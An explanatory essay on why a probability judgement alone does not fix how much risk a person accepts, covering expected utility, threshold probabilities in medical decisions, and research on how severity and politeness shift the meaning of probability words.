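# Risk tolerance, probability and the value of outcomes: why a probability judgement does not show how much risk a person will accept

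## Probability, utility and the meanings of "risk"

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk a person is willing to accept, usually for some benefit. People state it in words ("I can live with a small risk") or as a number, and economists and psychologists also infer it from people's choices. Decision theory, the study of how choices depend on beliefs and desires, distinguishes how likely a person thinks an outcome is from how much that outcome matters to them. Both affect risk tolerance, but a probability judgement covers only likelihood, so it cannot show by itself how much risk the person will accept.

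Suppose Ana and Ben each have a painful left wrist. An operation would cure the pain but could leave their fingertips permanently numb. The surgeon tells them that this happens to one patient in ten, and both think the figure fits their own case. Ana calls this a small risk and books the operation, while Ben calls it a moderate risk and puts up with the pain. Neither has made an error about probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) uses "pessimist" for someone who assigns bad outcomes a higher probability than the most plausible one, but Ben assigns the same probability as Ana. They differ because Ben plays the violin for a living, so numb fingertips would be worse for him.

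An outcome is one way things may turn out, including everything about it that the person cares about. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a person thinks an outcome is, and the probabilities of an option's possible outcomes add up to 1. Philosophers also call this a credence, to make clear that it is a person's degree of belief. The surgeon's record is evidence Ana can use to form her credence, but it does not settle it, because she still has to judge whether her wrist is like those in the record. People come close to knowing a probability outright only with devices such as dice and coins.

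Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The word has nothing to do with usefulness here, and the outcome need not involve money or the person's own comfort. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an option with outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, that is

p(x₁)·u(x₁) + p(x₂)·u(x₂) + …

where p stands for probability and u for utility. "Expected" is a slightly unfortunate word, because the sum is an average and may match none of the outcomes that can actually occur. Orthodox decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

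### Measuring utility with gambles

Utilities are harder to establish. Ana can easily say that she prefers the cure to her present wrist, and her present wrist to numb fingertips. But any three numbers in that order represent those preferences equally well, and comparing averages requires more than an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the problem with two even-chance gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers record only an order, the best outcome could be numbered 10 instead of 5. The second gamble would then average 5 and look better, even though the person's preferences among the four outcomes had not changed.

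The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern filled the gap by asking about gambles. In Ana's case, the best outcome (A) is the cure, the middle one (B) is the wrist as it is, and the worst (C) is numb fingertips. If Ana can choose between B for sure and a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise, she takes the gamble when A is nearly certain and keeps B when C is nearly certain. At some probability in between, she does not mind which she gets.

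Suppose Ana values B exactly as much as the gamble when the chance of A is 3/4. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the expected utility of the gamble is 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 3/4, so u(B) = 3/4 as well. On this scale, B lies three quarters of the way from C to A. *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016) uses the same fraction to explain the method and adds that the measurement assumes a gamble's value is the probability-weighted sum of the values of its prizes.

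Ben's answer is different. He would gamble on his fingertips only if the cure were at least 95% likely, so for him u(B) = 0.95. The real operation offers a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, which gives it an expected utility of 0.9 on both scales. That is more than Ana's 0.75 for leaving the wrist alone and less than Ben's 0.95. She accepts and he declines, both of them choose the option with the higher expected utility, and both use the same 10%. (Each person's point of indifference also fixes the highest chance of numbness they would accept.)

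Explaining Ben's refusal this way is somewhat circular, because the question that produced his 0.95 is so close to the decision itself. The number is informative only if it also fits his other choices. Suppose the surgeon offers him a newer technique with a 3% chance of numbness. Its expected utility is 0.97, so he ought to accept. If he refuses, no single utility for his present wrist can fit both that refusal and his answer to the earlier question.

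Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers fit all of a person's choices among gambles if and only if the person's preferences meet four conditions. Completeness means that the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good. Transitivity means that if they rank A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, they also rank A at least as high as C. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, minus the money. Continuity means that for any best, middle and worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one, as the question to Ana assumes. Independence means that if a person prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same chance of some third outcome does not change the preference.

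A person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The preferences only have to follow the pattern that calculating expected utility would produce; the person doesn't have to do the calculation. Not everyone accepts that rational preferences must meet the conditions. Critics have objected to Continuity, and the economist Maurice Allais devised a famous counterexample to Independence.

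### What the numbers mean

The choice of 0 and 1 for Ana's worst and best outcomes was arbitrary. She could instead put C at 1 and A at 5. B would then be at 4, still three quarters of the way from C to A. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant and adding another constant leaves every choice the same. On the new scale the operation is worth 4.6, which is still more than the 4 for her present wrist.

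Temperature works in the same way, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales as examples. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. But the rise from 10 to 20 is twice the rise from 10 to 15 on either scale. For utility, it is meaningless to call Ana's cure a third better than her present wrist (1 against 0.75), since on the other scale it is a quarter better (5 against 4). Ratios of differences are meaningful. On both of Ana's scales, the drop from B to C is three times the rise from B to A, so on this measure numb fingertips would be a loss three times as large as the gain from the cure. For Ben the ratio is 0.95 to 0.05, or nineteen.

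Ben's high ratio does not show that he dreads numbness more than Ana does. It may be high because numbness would end his career, or because his wrist hurts only a little and he has little to gain from a cure. Nor can we tell from their utilities whose feelings are stronger overall, since each scale has its own zero and its own unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people with identical preferences over every option and gamble. For one of them the outcomes run from a living hell to a dream come true, and for the other from bad to quite bad, yet their measured utilities would be the same. Putting everybody's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 makes the figures look comparable, but it is only a convention for writing them down.

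Even for one person, there is some doubt about what the measurement captures. Ben's 0.95 may reflect how much he prizes his fingertips, or he may dislike gambling and demand near-certainty before he will gamble on anything. It is also disputed whether utilities obtained from gambles measure strength of preference, meaning how much more a person values one outcome than another when no chance is involved. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and that the economist Kenneth Arrow had called numerical utility under certainty meaningless. Allais, however, thought that a proper theory needed such a measure.

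The distinction between value and odds is much older than these disputes. Daniel Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, the English version of a Latin paper of 1738, imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought that the poor man might sensibly sell it for 9,000 ducats and that a rich man would be ill-advised not to buy it at that price. Both face the same odds, but a thousand ducats matter more to the poor man. Bernoulli also considered a Petersburg merchant who expects goods worth 10,000 rubles by sea, when five ships in a hundred are lost and insurance costs 800 rubles. He calculated that the merchant should insure only if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a way to derive both a person's beliefs and values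 from preferences, though without a full proof. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 dealt with gambles whose probabilities are given. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces Savage's theory to Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who defined probability through betting, with money in place of utility, and to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who supplied the utility. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, derived probability and utility together from one set of axioms about preference.

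### What "a small risk" may refer to

So far "risk" has gone undefined, and Ana and Ben may not mean the same thing by it. In everyday speech the word refers, rather loosely, to any situation in which something bad may or may not happen, and a speaker who calls a risk small may be thinking of the chance of the bad outcome or of how bad it would be. Technical writers have added sharper senses. Risk analysts multiply the chance by the badness and call the result, the expected loss, the risk. Economists who study investments mean the spread of the possible results. The differences are easiest to see with money. Here are four ways to lose some:

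| Option | Chance of loss | Size of loss | Expected loss | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed charge | 100% | €100 | €100 | €0 |
| A coin toss | 50% | €200 | €100 | €100 |
| A one-in-ten gamble | 10% | €1,000 | €100 | €300 |
| A one-in-a-hundred gamble | 1% | €10,000 | €100 | about €995 |

All four options, including the fixed charge, have an expected loss of €100, so they are equally risky if "risk" means expected loss. The one-in-a-hundred gamble is the least risky if "risk" means the chance of losing, and the most risky if it means the size of the loss or the spread of results. The standard deviation, in the last column, measures how far results typically lie from their average. Harry Markowitz and James Tobin made it the usual gauge of riskiness in the study of investments in the 1950s. In 1970 Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz proposed another criterion,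 that a gamble becomes riskier when probability moves from the middle of the range towards the ends while the average stays the same. By this criterion, each row of the table is riskier than the row above it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, risk analysts took up the expected-loss sense with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American assessment of nuclear power plants, and it is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. Some analysts regard it as the only correct one. The entry also cites linguistic evidence that technical definitions have had practically no effect on how other people use the word. "Risk" can also refer to the unwanted event itself, as when someone lists lung cancer among the risks of smoking, or to its cause, as when someone calls smoking a health risk. In ordinary use, the word also tends to suggest something objective. A walker may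 be unsure whether grass snakes are poisonous, but because they are not, most people would say there is no risk of poisoning. This may be why "small" and "moderate" sound like conflicting claims about a single fact about the operation, so that one speaker must be wrong.

Ana's "small risk" could mean several things. If she means the chance, she and Ben agree that it is 10% and differ only over what to call it. She may mean the harm, because numb fingertips would be a minor nuisance to someone who does not play the violin. If she means the expected loss, as a risk analyst would, its size depends on the unit. It is a tenth of a numb hand for both patients, but in utility it is a separate figure for each, on scales that nobody can compare. An investor would probably mean the spread of results, but that is the least natural reading for an operation. Ana may also mean no quantity at all, only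 that the risk is small enough for her to take, and then the word expresses her decision as well as her estimate.

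## The highest acceptable probability as a ratio of utilities

Ana accepts a 10% chance of numb fingertips and Ben refuses it, but we can't tell from their answers the highest chance each would accept. That limit depends on the utilities of the good outcome, the bad outcome and the safe option the person would otherwise choose.

Call the safe option S. The risky option leads to a good outcome G or a bad outcome B, and p is the probability of B, so the probability of G is 1 − p. (In the measurement of Ana's utilities, B stood for the middle outcome. From here on it is the bad one.) Assume that the person prefers G to S and S to B. The expected utility of the risky option is

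(1 − p)·u(G) + p·u(B)

and multiplying out the first bracket turns this into

u(G) − p·[u(G) − u(B)].

In this form, the risky option is worth as much as the good outcome, less a deduction for the risk. The deduction is the drop from the good outcome to the bad one, multiplied by the chance of that drop. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, a paper on nuclear safety, calls this product the value of the risk. The risky option is better than the safe one when

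u(G) − p·[u(G) − u(B)] > u(S)

which we can rearrange as

u(G) − u(S) > p·[u(G) − u(B)].

Since u(G) − u(B) is positive, dividing both sides by it leaves the inequality pointing the same way. The risky option is therefore better only when p is below

p* = [u(G) − u(S)] / [u(G) − u(B)].

In this threshold probability, the numerator is the utility the person stands to gain over the safe option, and the denominator is the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. At p*, the person is indifferent between the two options. The result is sometimes easier to use as odds: at the threshold, the odds of the bad outcome, p* to 1 − p*, equal the ratio of the possible gain, u(G) − u(S), to the possible loss, u(S) − u(B).

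The threshold is a ratio of differences between utilities, so it does not depend on the arbitrary zero or unit of the utility scale. Ana's and Ben's thresholds are probabilities, so they can be compared directly even though their utilities cannot.

### Ana's threshold and Ben's

Suppose Ana reconsiders and values her present wrist slightly more than before, at 80 on a scale where the cure is 100 and numb fingertips are 0. Her threshold is then (100 − 80)/(100 − 0), or 20%. Ben also puts the cure at 100 and his present wrist at 80, but he puts numb fingertips at −300. (The minus sign has no special meaning, because the zero is arbitrary.) His threshold is (100 − 80)/(100 + 300), or 5%.

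Ana and Ben both believe that the chance of numbness is 10%. The operation has an expected utility of 0.9 · 100 + 0.1 · 0 = 90 for Ana, compared with 80 for leaving the wrist alone, so she accepts. Its expected utility for Ben is 0.9 · 100 + 0.1 · (−300) = 60, which is less than 80, so he declines.

Ben's numbers differ from Ana's only for numbness, partly because of how we set the scales. We can fix two points on each person's scale, and here we fixed the cure and the present wrist. If we had fixed the cure at 100 and numbness at 0 for both, Ben's present wrist would have come out at 95, and the whole difference would have appeared there. Either set of numbers gives him a threshold of 5%. We put the difference in the bad outcome because we know that Ben plays the violin for a living.

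The fallback matters as much as the bad outcome. The table shows how each threshold changes if the present wrist is better or worse and everything else stays the same.

| Utility of the present wrist | Ana's threshold (numbness at 0) | Ben's threshold (numbness at −300) |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 80 | 20% | 5% |
| 60 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 80% | 20% |

If Ben's wrist hurt so much that living with it were worth only 20, he would accept up to a 20% chance of numbness, as Ana does now, even though he would be no bolder and numbness would be just as disastrous for him. If Ana had only a slight ache, and living with it were worth 95, she would turn down the operation she has just booked.

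We can also hold the chance at 10% and calculate how good the present wrist must be before the person should leave it alone, which is 90 for Ana and 60 for Ben. Medical decision analysts have used both versions. The *two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* starts from two earlier approaches, which set a threshold on the probability of disease and on the patient's utility for their current state of health, respectively.

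### What a limit leaves out

A probability alone therefore cannot show whether a risk is acceptable. Ten per cent is below Ana's threshold and above Ben's, so Ana would accept the risk and Ben would not. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) go further in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*: "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" The formula gives the same result for a risk that brings no benefit. The good outcome is then no better than the safe option, so the top of the fraction is zero and so is the threshold.

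Kaplan and Garrick add that even a risk worth its benefit is unacceptable if the person can get the same benefit with less risk. Suppose the surgeon offers Ana the newer technique, which cures the wrist just as well and leaves only 3% of patients numb. Her fallback is now the newer technique, with an expected utility of 97, so her threshold for the old operation falls from 20% to 3%, although her feelings about the cure and numbness haven't changed. Ben's threshold for the old operation is also 3%, and so is everyone else's, because the two operations have the same possible outcomes and differ only in their chances.

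In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) reach a similar view about technological hazards. They treat every question of acceptable risk as a choice between alternatives, and conclude that there is no "single all-purpose number" for the risk that a society accepts. They also doubt that anyone can fully separate facts from values, because people's beliefs affect their values, and their values affect which facts they look for. The example of Ana and Ben is simpler than most real cases in this respect, since a violinist who dreads numbness may well come to believe that its probability is higher than the surgeon's figure.

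Someone who says "I would accept 5%" implies that the possible loss is nineteen times the possible gain, but doesn't fix the size of either. Utilities of 100, 95 and 0 fit that statement, as do 100, 80 and −300, and infinitely many other sets. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* treats this as a convenience, because a decision analysis with a single threshold gives exactly the same result as one with four utilities, so the analyst can skip the utilities. But the analyst cannot work out the utilities from the threshold without further information.

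The limit is also incomplete until the speaker names the alternative and the benefit. Researchers who study patients' preferences include both in the question. *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis* estimated how much extra risk patients with this chronic bowel disease would accept, on average, for a better drug. For a rise in the chance of lasting remission from 20% to 40%, patients would accept a further 2.0% chance of serious infection, 1.4% of a blood clot or 0.7% of cancer. The gain is the same in all three cases, so the limit is lower for worse harms. For a rise from 20% to 60%, the limits roughly doubled, to 4.0%, 2.7% and 1.5%. This is probably due in part to the statistical model, which seems to have given each step of improvement the same value. Patients would also accept a 0.8% chance of infection just to take a tablet instead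 of an infusion. Their tolerance for the risk of infection therefore depends on what they would get in return.

*Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, on a cell therapy for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, likewise defines a maximum acceptable risk only for a stated benefit. Measuring utilities with gambles, as with Ana and Ben, uses the threshold formula in reverse, calculating utilities from the highest risk a person will accept. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, patients say what percentage risk of the worst outcome they would accept for the best one.

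### Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold

Medicine has used this kind of reasoning explicitly since 1975, when the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked when a doctor should treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, write that the model assumes a single possible illness and a treatment that is effective but can harm patients whether or not they are ill. The doctor cannot remove the uncertainty and has to choose whether to treat.

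There are four possible outcomes, since the patient is ill or not and the doctor treats or does not. The benefit of treatment is the difference in utility, for a patient who is ill, between being treated and going untreated. The harm is the difference, for a patient who is not ill, between going untreated and being treated. If P is the probability of illness, treatment is better when

P × benefit > (1 − P) × harm

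that is, when P is greater than harm / (benefit + harm). Pauker and Kassirer wrote the same quantity as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). A high probability counts in favour of the risky option here, because P is the chance that the treatment will help. Ana's case fits the same pattern. Her benefit is 20 and her harm is 80, so she should have the operation when the chance of success is above 80/100, which means a chance of numbness below 20%.

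Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, works through a case of possible deep vein thrombosis, a clot usually in the leg, for which the treatment is a blood-thinning drug. The figures are chances of death in the short term:

| | Treated | Not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has a clot | 2% | 10% |
| Patient has no clot | 1% | 0% |

Treatment lowers the risk of death from 10% to 2% in a patient with a clot, a benefit of 8 percentage points, and carries a 1% risk of fatal bleeding in a patient without one, so the threshold is 1/(8 + 1), or about 11%. If a patient has a 20% chance of a clot, the chance of death is 0.2 · 2% + 0.8 · 1% = 1.2% with treatment and 0.2 · 10% = 2% without it, so treatment is better. At a 5% chance of a clot, the figures are 1.05% and 0.5%, so not treating is better. A doctor who thinks the patient probably has no clot may therefore still be right to treat,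 as long as the chance of one is above 11%. Habbema's threshold also does not require exact figures. If the benefit is between five and fifteen times the harm, the threshold is between about 6% and 17%, and the decision is clear for patients whose chance of a clot is outside that range.

Habbema counts every death equally, but a patient might not. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a factor for how heavily the patient weighs harm from the treatment against harm from the disease. Suppose a patient regards a death caused by the drug as twice as bad as a death from the clot, and half the deaths among treated patients with clots are due to bleeding. The threshold then doubles from 1/9 to 2/9 (about 22%). If two patients each have a 15% chance of a clot, the one who counts all deaths equally should take the drug and the one who counts a drug death double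 should not, even though they have the same doctor, test results and death rates.

Pauker and Kassirer's second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of a further test. In Habbema's example, an X-ray of the veins settles whether there is a clot but kills 0.2% of patients. The test is better than doing nothing when P × 8% exceeds 0.2%, which is when P is above 2.5%. It is better than treating at once when (1 − P) × 1% exceeds 0.2%, which is when P is below 80%. Between 2.5% and 80%, the patient should have the test. The old threshold of 11% no longer applies because it falls within this range.

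Guidelines on preventing clots in hospital patients recommend blood thinners only for those at "high risk", without giving a probability. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, looked for a threshold using a survey of 214 physicians and the records of 47,889 patients at Cleveland Clinic hospitals. They valued a year of healthy life at $100,000 and calculated a threshold of a 1.0% chance of a clot. When they ignored costs, the threshold fell to 0.3%, and every patient qualified for the drug. The median physician considered a 5% chance to be high risk. At that threshold, fewer than 4% of patients would receive the drug.

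The physicians' behaviour implied a different threshold again. Mittman and colleagues put it at 1.25%, the predicted risk at which they estimated that a patient had an even chance of receiving the drug. The physicians probably did not use this as a strict cutoff, because they treated 61% of the patients and only 26% were above it. Their stated threshold of 5% does not fit their behaviour either, and anyone who relied on it alone would have badly misjudged which patients they were willing to treat.

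### Whether people have to calculate

One objection is that hardly anyone decides like this. Ben turned down the surgeon without calculating the difference between utilities, and Gouvernet and colleagues note that people have trouble with probabilities and with measuring utilities.

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested how closely physicians follow the model. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, short cases of possible pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The probability of an embolism was always 50%, and the researchers varied only the ratio of benefit to harm. In the basic case 40 of the 41 would treat, compared with 16 when the ratio was worse and all 41 when it was better. Cases of leukaemia showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that a probability alone does not settle a decision, though at least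 in the basic case the researchers had told participants the probability above which treatment was justified, and some may have just applied it. A model that combined calculation with intuition and anticipated regret fitted individual answers better than expected utility did.

The formula does not need to describe how people decide. They may act out of habit, out of fear or on a friend's advice, but given what they believe about the chances, their decision still commits them to something about their values. Even if neither has thought of the number nine, Ana's acceptance of a 10% chance of numbness commits her to the view that the possible loss is less than nine times the possible gain, and Ben's refusal commits him to the view that it is more than nine times the gain.

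People can check a decision by comparing the ratio of utilities it implies with their own estimate of that ratio. Suppose Ben decides on reflection that the loss from numb fingertips would be about five times the gain from the cure. His threshold should then be 1/6, or about 17%, so he should accept an operation that he believes has a 10% chance of causing numbness. To be consistent, he has to change his refusal, his estimate of five, or his belief about the chance.

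He could also reject expected utility itself. The formula assumes that halving the chance of the bad outcome halves the deduction for risk, and not everyone finds that natural. Momal asked colleagues at the French institute for nuclear safety how far the probability of a severe accident would have to fall for the risk to be halved. At most 30% of the 37 who replied gave answers that matched expected utility throughout, and the rest mostly wanted the probability to fall further. They found the questions very hard, and some seem to have used a rule of thumb, so this is weak evidence about what they really valued. But if Ben sincerely thinks about probabilities in that way, his refusal at 10% no longer commits him to a ratio of nine. (Another worry is that a threshold explained by utilities, when the utilities came from thresholds, is no explanation at all.)

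## Calling a probability small or moderate: how the badness of the outcome changes the words

The threshold formula needs a probability that the person's utilities have not already influenced. Ana and Ben have one, because both took their 10% from the surgeon's record. But people often give only a word such as "small" or "moderate", and the listener has to guess the figure.

Suppose Ana tells a friend that the chance of numbness is small. She may be reporting a belief about likelihood, which the friend can check against the surgeon's record. She may instead be judging the chance and the stakes together. Someone can call a 10% chance of rain small and a 10% chance of a plane crash enormous without misunderstanding percentages. Or Ana may have chosen the word because her friend worries about her and "one in ten" would sound alarming. The friend then learns little about her belief or her values.

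A person can believe a probability and still not know whether to feel relieved by it. A woman who had feared a 30% chance of getting some disease will find it good news that the chance for women is 12%. If she then reads that the chance for men is 3%, the 12% probably stops being good news, although her belief about her own chance is the same.

Psychologists use the term "severity effect" for the tendency to give or read a higher likelihood for a worse outcome when the stated chance is the same. Several experiments have found it in the numbers people give as well as in their adjectives, so it could do more harm than if it changed only their wording.

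### Turning words into numbers

Probability words are vague even when severity plays no part. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, reports that people take "likely" to mean anything between 0.5 and 0.99, with most answers around 0.8. The number also depends on the event. People give "likely" rain in London a higher number than "likely" rain in Cairo, because it rains more in London. The number they give is a weighted average of what the word means on its own and the event's base rate, which is how often it generally happens.

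Grave outcomes are usually rarer than mild ones, so the effect of severity is hard to separate from that of the base rate. Weber and Hilton (1990) tried to do so in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*. In one comparison, they asked people to interpret a "slight chance" of gastric disturbances and a "slight chance" of skin cancer. Most people gave the stomach trouble the higher number, which seems to contradict a severity effect. But those who thought they were equally prone to both conditions gave skin cancer the higher number. For the others, the difference in base rates probably outweighed the effect of severity. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither base rate nor severity explained.

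A cleaner test keeps the event the same and changes only its consequences. Adam Harris and Adam Corner did this in 2011 with a forecast that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Some readers were told that the rise would make an island disappear, and others that high cliffs protected the island. Readers took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the island would disappear. The base rate cannot explain this, because cliffs do not change how likely the sea is to rise. Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag had earlier compared a hurricane with snow flurries, which differ in frequency as well as harm, so their result could not isolate the effect of severity.

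The readers in the island experiment answered with numbers, so their answers are hard to explain as judgements of chance and stakes combined. They seem to have taken the same phrase to mean a greater chance when the outcome was worse.

### Did the doctor mean it, or was he being kind?

Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006) that listeners correct for politeness, because people often use words like "possibly" to soften a message rather than to express doubt. If someone tells you that people possibly avoid you because of your bad breath, you don't conclude that the chance is moderate. A doctor has more reason to soften worse news, so a patient who hears "possibly" before a grave diagnosis may suspect that the doctor is nearly certain.

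To test this, Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked people in France to imagine that their family doctor had told them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same for deafness. The two conditions had similar base rates, with about 4% of the French population developing each in a year. For each condition, participants rated how well each of ten percentages, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" because he was unsure or because he wanted to be tactful. Bonnefon and Villejoubert excluded 131 people who thought insomnia was worse news than deafness, leaving 810. The table gives the average percentage that people rated as the best match, written as a probability.

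| What participants thought "possibly" expressed | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Tact | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| All participants | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Overall, participants judged possible deafness more probable than possible insomnia. But the table shows almost no difference between the conditions among participants who thought the doctor was unsure, or among those who thought the doctor was being tactful. The overall gap arises because 60% of participants thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, and only 17.4% thought so about insomnia. If only 17.4% had thought so about deafness too, its average would have been about 0.58, and the gap would have disappeared. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, the averages were 0.57 for insomnia and 0.56 for deafness.

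Bonnefon and Villejoubert did not control what people thought of the doctor's motives, and asked about them only after the ratings. Someone who already found deafness probable for another reason could have explained the doctor's "possibly" as tact afterwards. The 295 may then be people whom severity did not affect. In Clelland's (2022) thesis on health information, *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension*, people thought it tactful to say that "a few people" suffer deafness as a side effect, but they did not judge deafness any more likely as a result. So listeners do not always raise their estimate to allow for politeness, even when they notice it.

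If politeness is the right explanation, the badness of the outcome changes how listeners interpret the word but not what the speaker believes. Listeners will be wrong whenever the speaker was unsure rather than polite.

### What speakers do with bad news

Listeners have some grounds for suspecting that speakers soften the probability of a bad outcome. In *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?* (2013), Juanchich and Sirota told some speakers to be informative, others to be tactful and others to be cautious. The tactful and cautious speakers conveyed a lower probability of a bad outcome than the informative ones. But these speakers were following instructions, so the experiment did not show what people do when nobody tells them to be tactful.

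Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, therefore let speakers choose the phrase. They asked 132 Americans to imagine telling a friend that his newly bought used car might break down, and that his stocks might lose value, when they believed the chance was 50% in each case. Participants chose one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and gave their reason. About 42% of the reasons were to be tactful or to avoid being wrong. The table shows how many speakers chose a phrase that meant less than an even chance.

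| Reason for the choice of phrase | Stocks | Car |
|---|---|---|
| To convey the probability they had in mind | 6% | 14% |
| To be tactful | 26% | 51% |
| To be cautious, in case they were wrong | 47% | 42% |

Speakers did soften their words, but not so much that the friend would greatly underestimate the probability. Sirota and Juanchich asked participants what number each phrase meant to them. On average, speakers who only wanted to inform chose phrases that they took to mean about 57%, more than the 50% they had in mind. Tactful speakers' phrases meant about 50% and cautious speakers' about 46%. A listener who assumed that tactful speakers understate, and added ten points to compensate, would have been further from the truth than one who took them at their word. Participants only imagined the conversation, and Sirota and Juanchich expect people to soften more in real ones.

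Four participants wrote in a different reason. They had deliberately exaggerated the chance because they thought it better to be safe than sorry. This was rare in a conversation between friends, but people whose job is to issue warnings may do it more often.

### Forecasters with the figure in front of them

In two studies published in 2024, psychologists in Britain and weather services in Southeast Asia tested whether giving people numbers instead of vague words would remove this effect. The participants were 363 weather professionals. Forecasters in Southeast Asia issue warnings using a grid with four rows for likelihood, from very low to high, and four columns for severity, from minimal to severe. Participants saw an impact of heavy rain or flooding with a numerical likelihood, such as 10–30%, and clicked the cell for the warning they would issue.

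The grid makes this a demanding test because forecasters can stress how bad a flood would be by choosing a different column, without raising the likelihood. If severity does not affect how they rate likelihood, they should always put the same percentage in the same row.

The first study, with 150 participants, found that forecasters in the Philippines chose higher rows for worse impacts, while those in Indonesia did not. The second, with 213, found the effect in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. The results therefore reversed in the two countries that took part in both studies. The researchers tentatively suggest that the effect did not appear in Malaysia and the Philippines because participants there read the material in English, which was not their first language. This does not explain the Philippine result very well, because forecasters there had also read English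 in the first study and had shown the effect. It may have mattered more that the email inviting Filipino forecasters to the second study mistakenly included the research questions.

When the researchers used each forecaster's own rating of severity instead of the intended one, they found a link between severity and likelihood in every country in both studies. This evidence is weaker, because forecasters who raise both ratings for any event that people should prepare for would produce the same link. The researchers also checked whether forecasters were aiming for a cell of a more alarming colour, and concluded that this was not the main cause.

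Base rates may be part of the explanation too. A 40% chance is high for a severe flood that normally has a 20% chance, but low for an event that normally has a 60% chance. Forecasters who chose a higher row for the rarer event may have been comparing its probability with the usual one, as the woman who read about the disease might have done. But the researchers mention later work of their own in which the effect remained when they kept the event the same and changed only its consequences.

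Most of the forecasters did not think they raised the likelihood when an impact was severe. In the second study, the researchers described a severe impact with a low likelihood and offered two warnings, one of which raised the likelihood row as well as the severity column. Between 17% and 19% of participants in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines chose the warning with the raised likelihood, as did 32% in Vietnam. How often forecasters said they would raise the likelihood was unrelated to how often they had done so in the main task.

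The same people then read warnings and translated them into percentages. In Indonesia and Vietnam, they gave higher percentages for severe impacts than for minor ones in the same row. In Malaysia they did so only for the rows "medium" and "high", and in the Philippines they did not. The effect may therefore occur twice in one warning, first when a forecaster turns 30% into "medium" because the flood would be severe, and again when a colleague reads "medium" as 70% for the same reason.

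### Stating the exact chance

The forecasters worked with ranges, which leave some room for judgement. Clelland and Haigh (2024), in *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola*, used exact ratios in two experiments with 1,318 participants. They varied the severity of the outcome and how the chance was written, for example "1 in 100" or "10 in 1000". These are equal, but people judge the first to be more likely (the 1-in-X bias). A severe outcome and the 1-in-X format each raised people's judgements of the chance, and neither changed the size of the other's effect, so judgements were highest when the two were combined.

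A judgement like this is hard to interpret. A high rating for Ebola may reflect both the chance and the severity of the outcome, because people find it hard to ignore severity when a researcher asks how likely something seems. It may not mean that the reader disbelieves the ratio, since nobody who reads "1 in 10" needs to estimate anything. The 1-in-X format, at least, changed people's ratings but not whether they said they would accept or refuse a treatment.

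Politeness may affect how people interpret numbers as well as words. Sirota and Juanchich (2012), in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, ran four experiments on whether listeners think a speaker has softened a numerical probability. Listeners who thought the speaker was polite or cautious took the probability to be higher than the number stated. A patient would then mistrust "10%" for the same reason as "possibly", though a patient who has seen the surgeon's record has less reason to.

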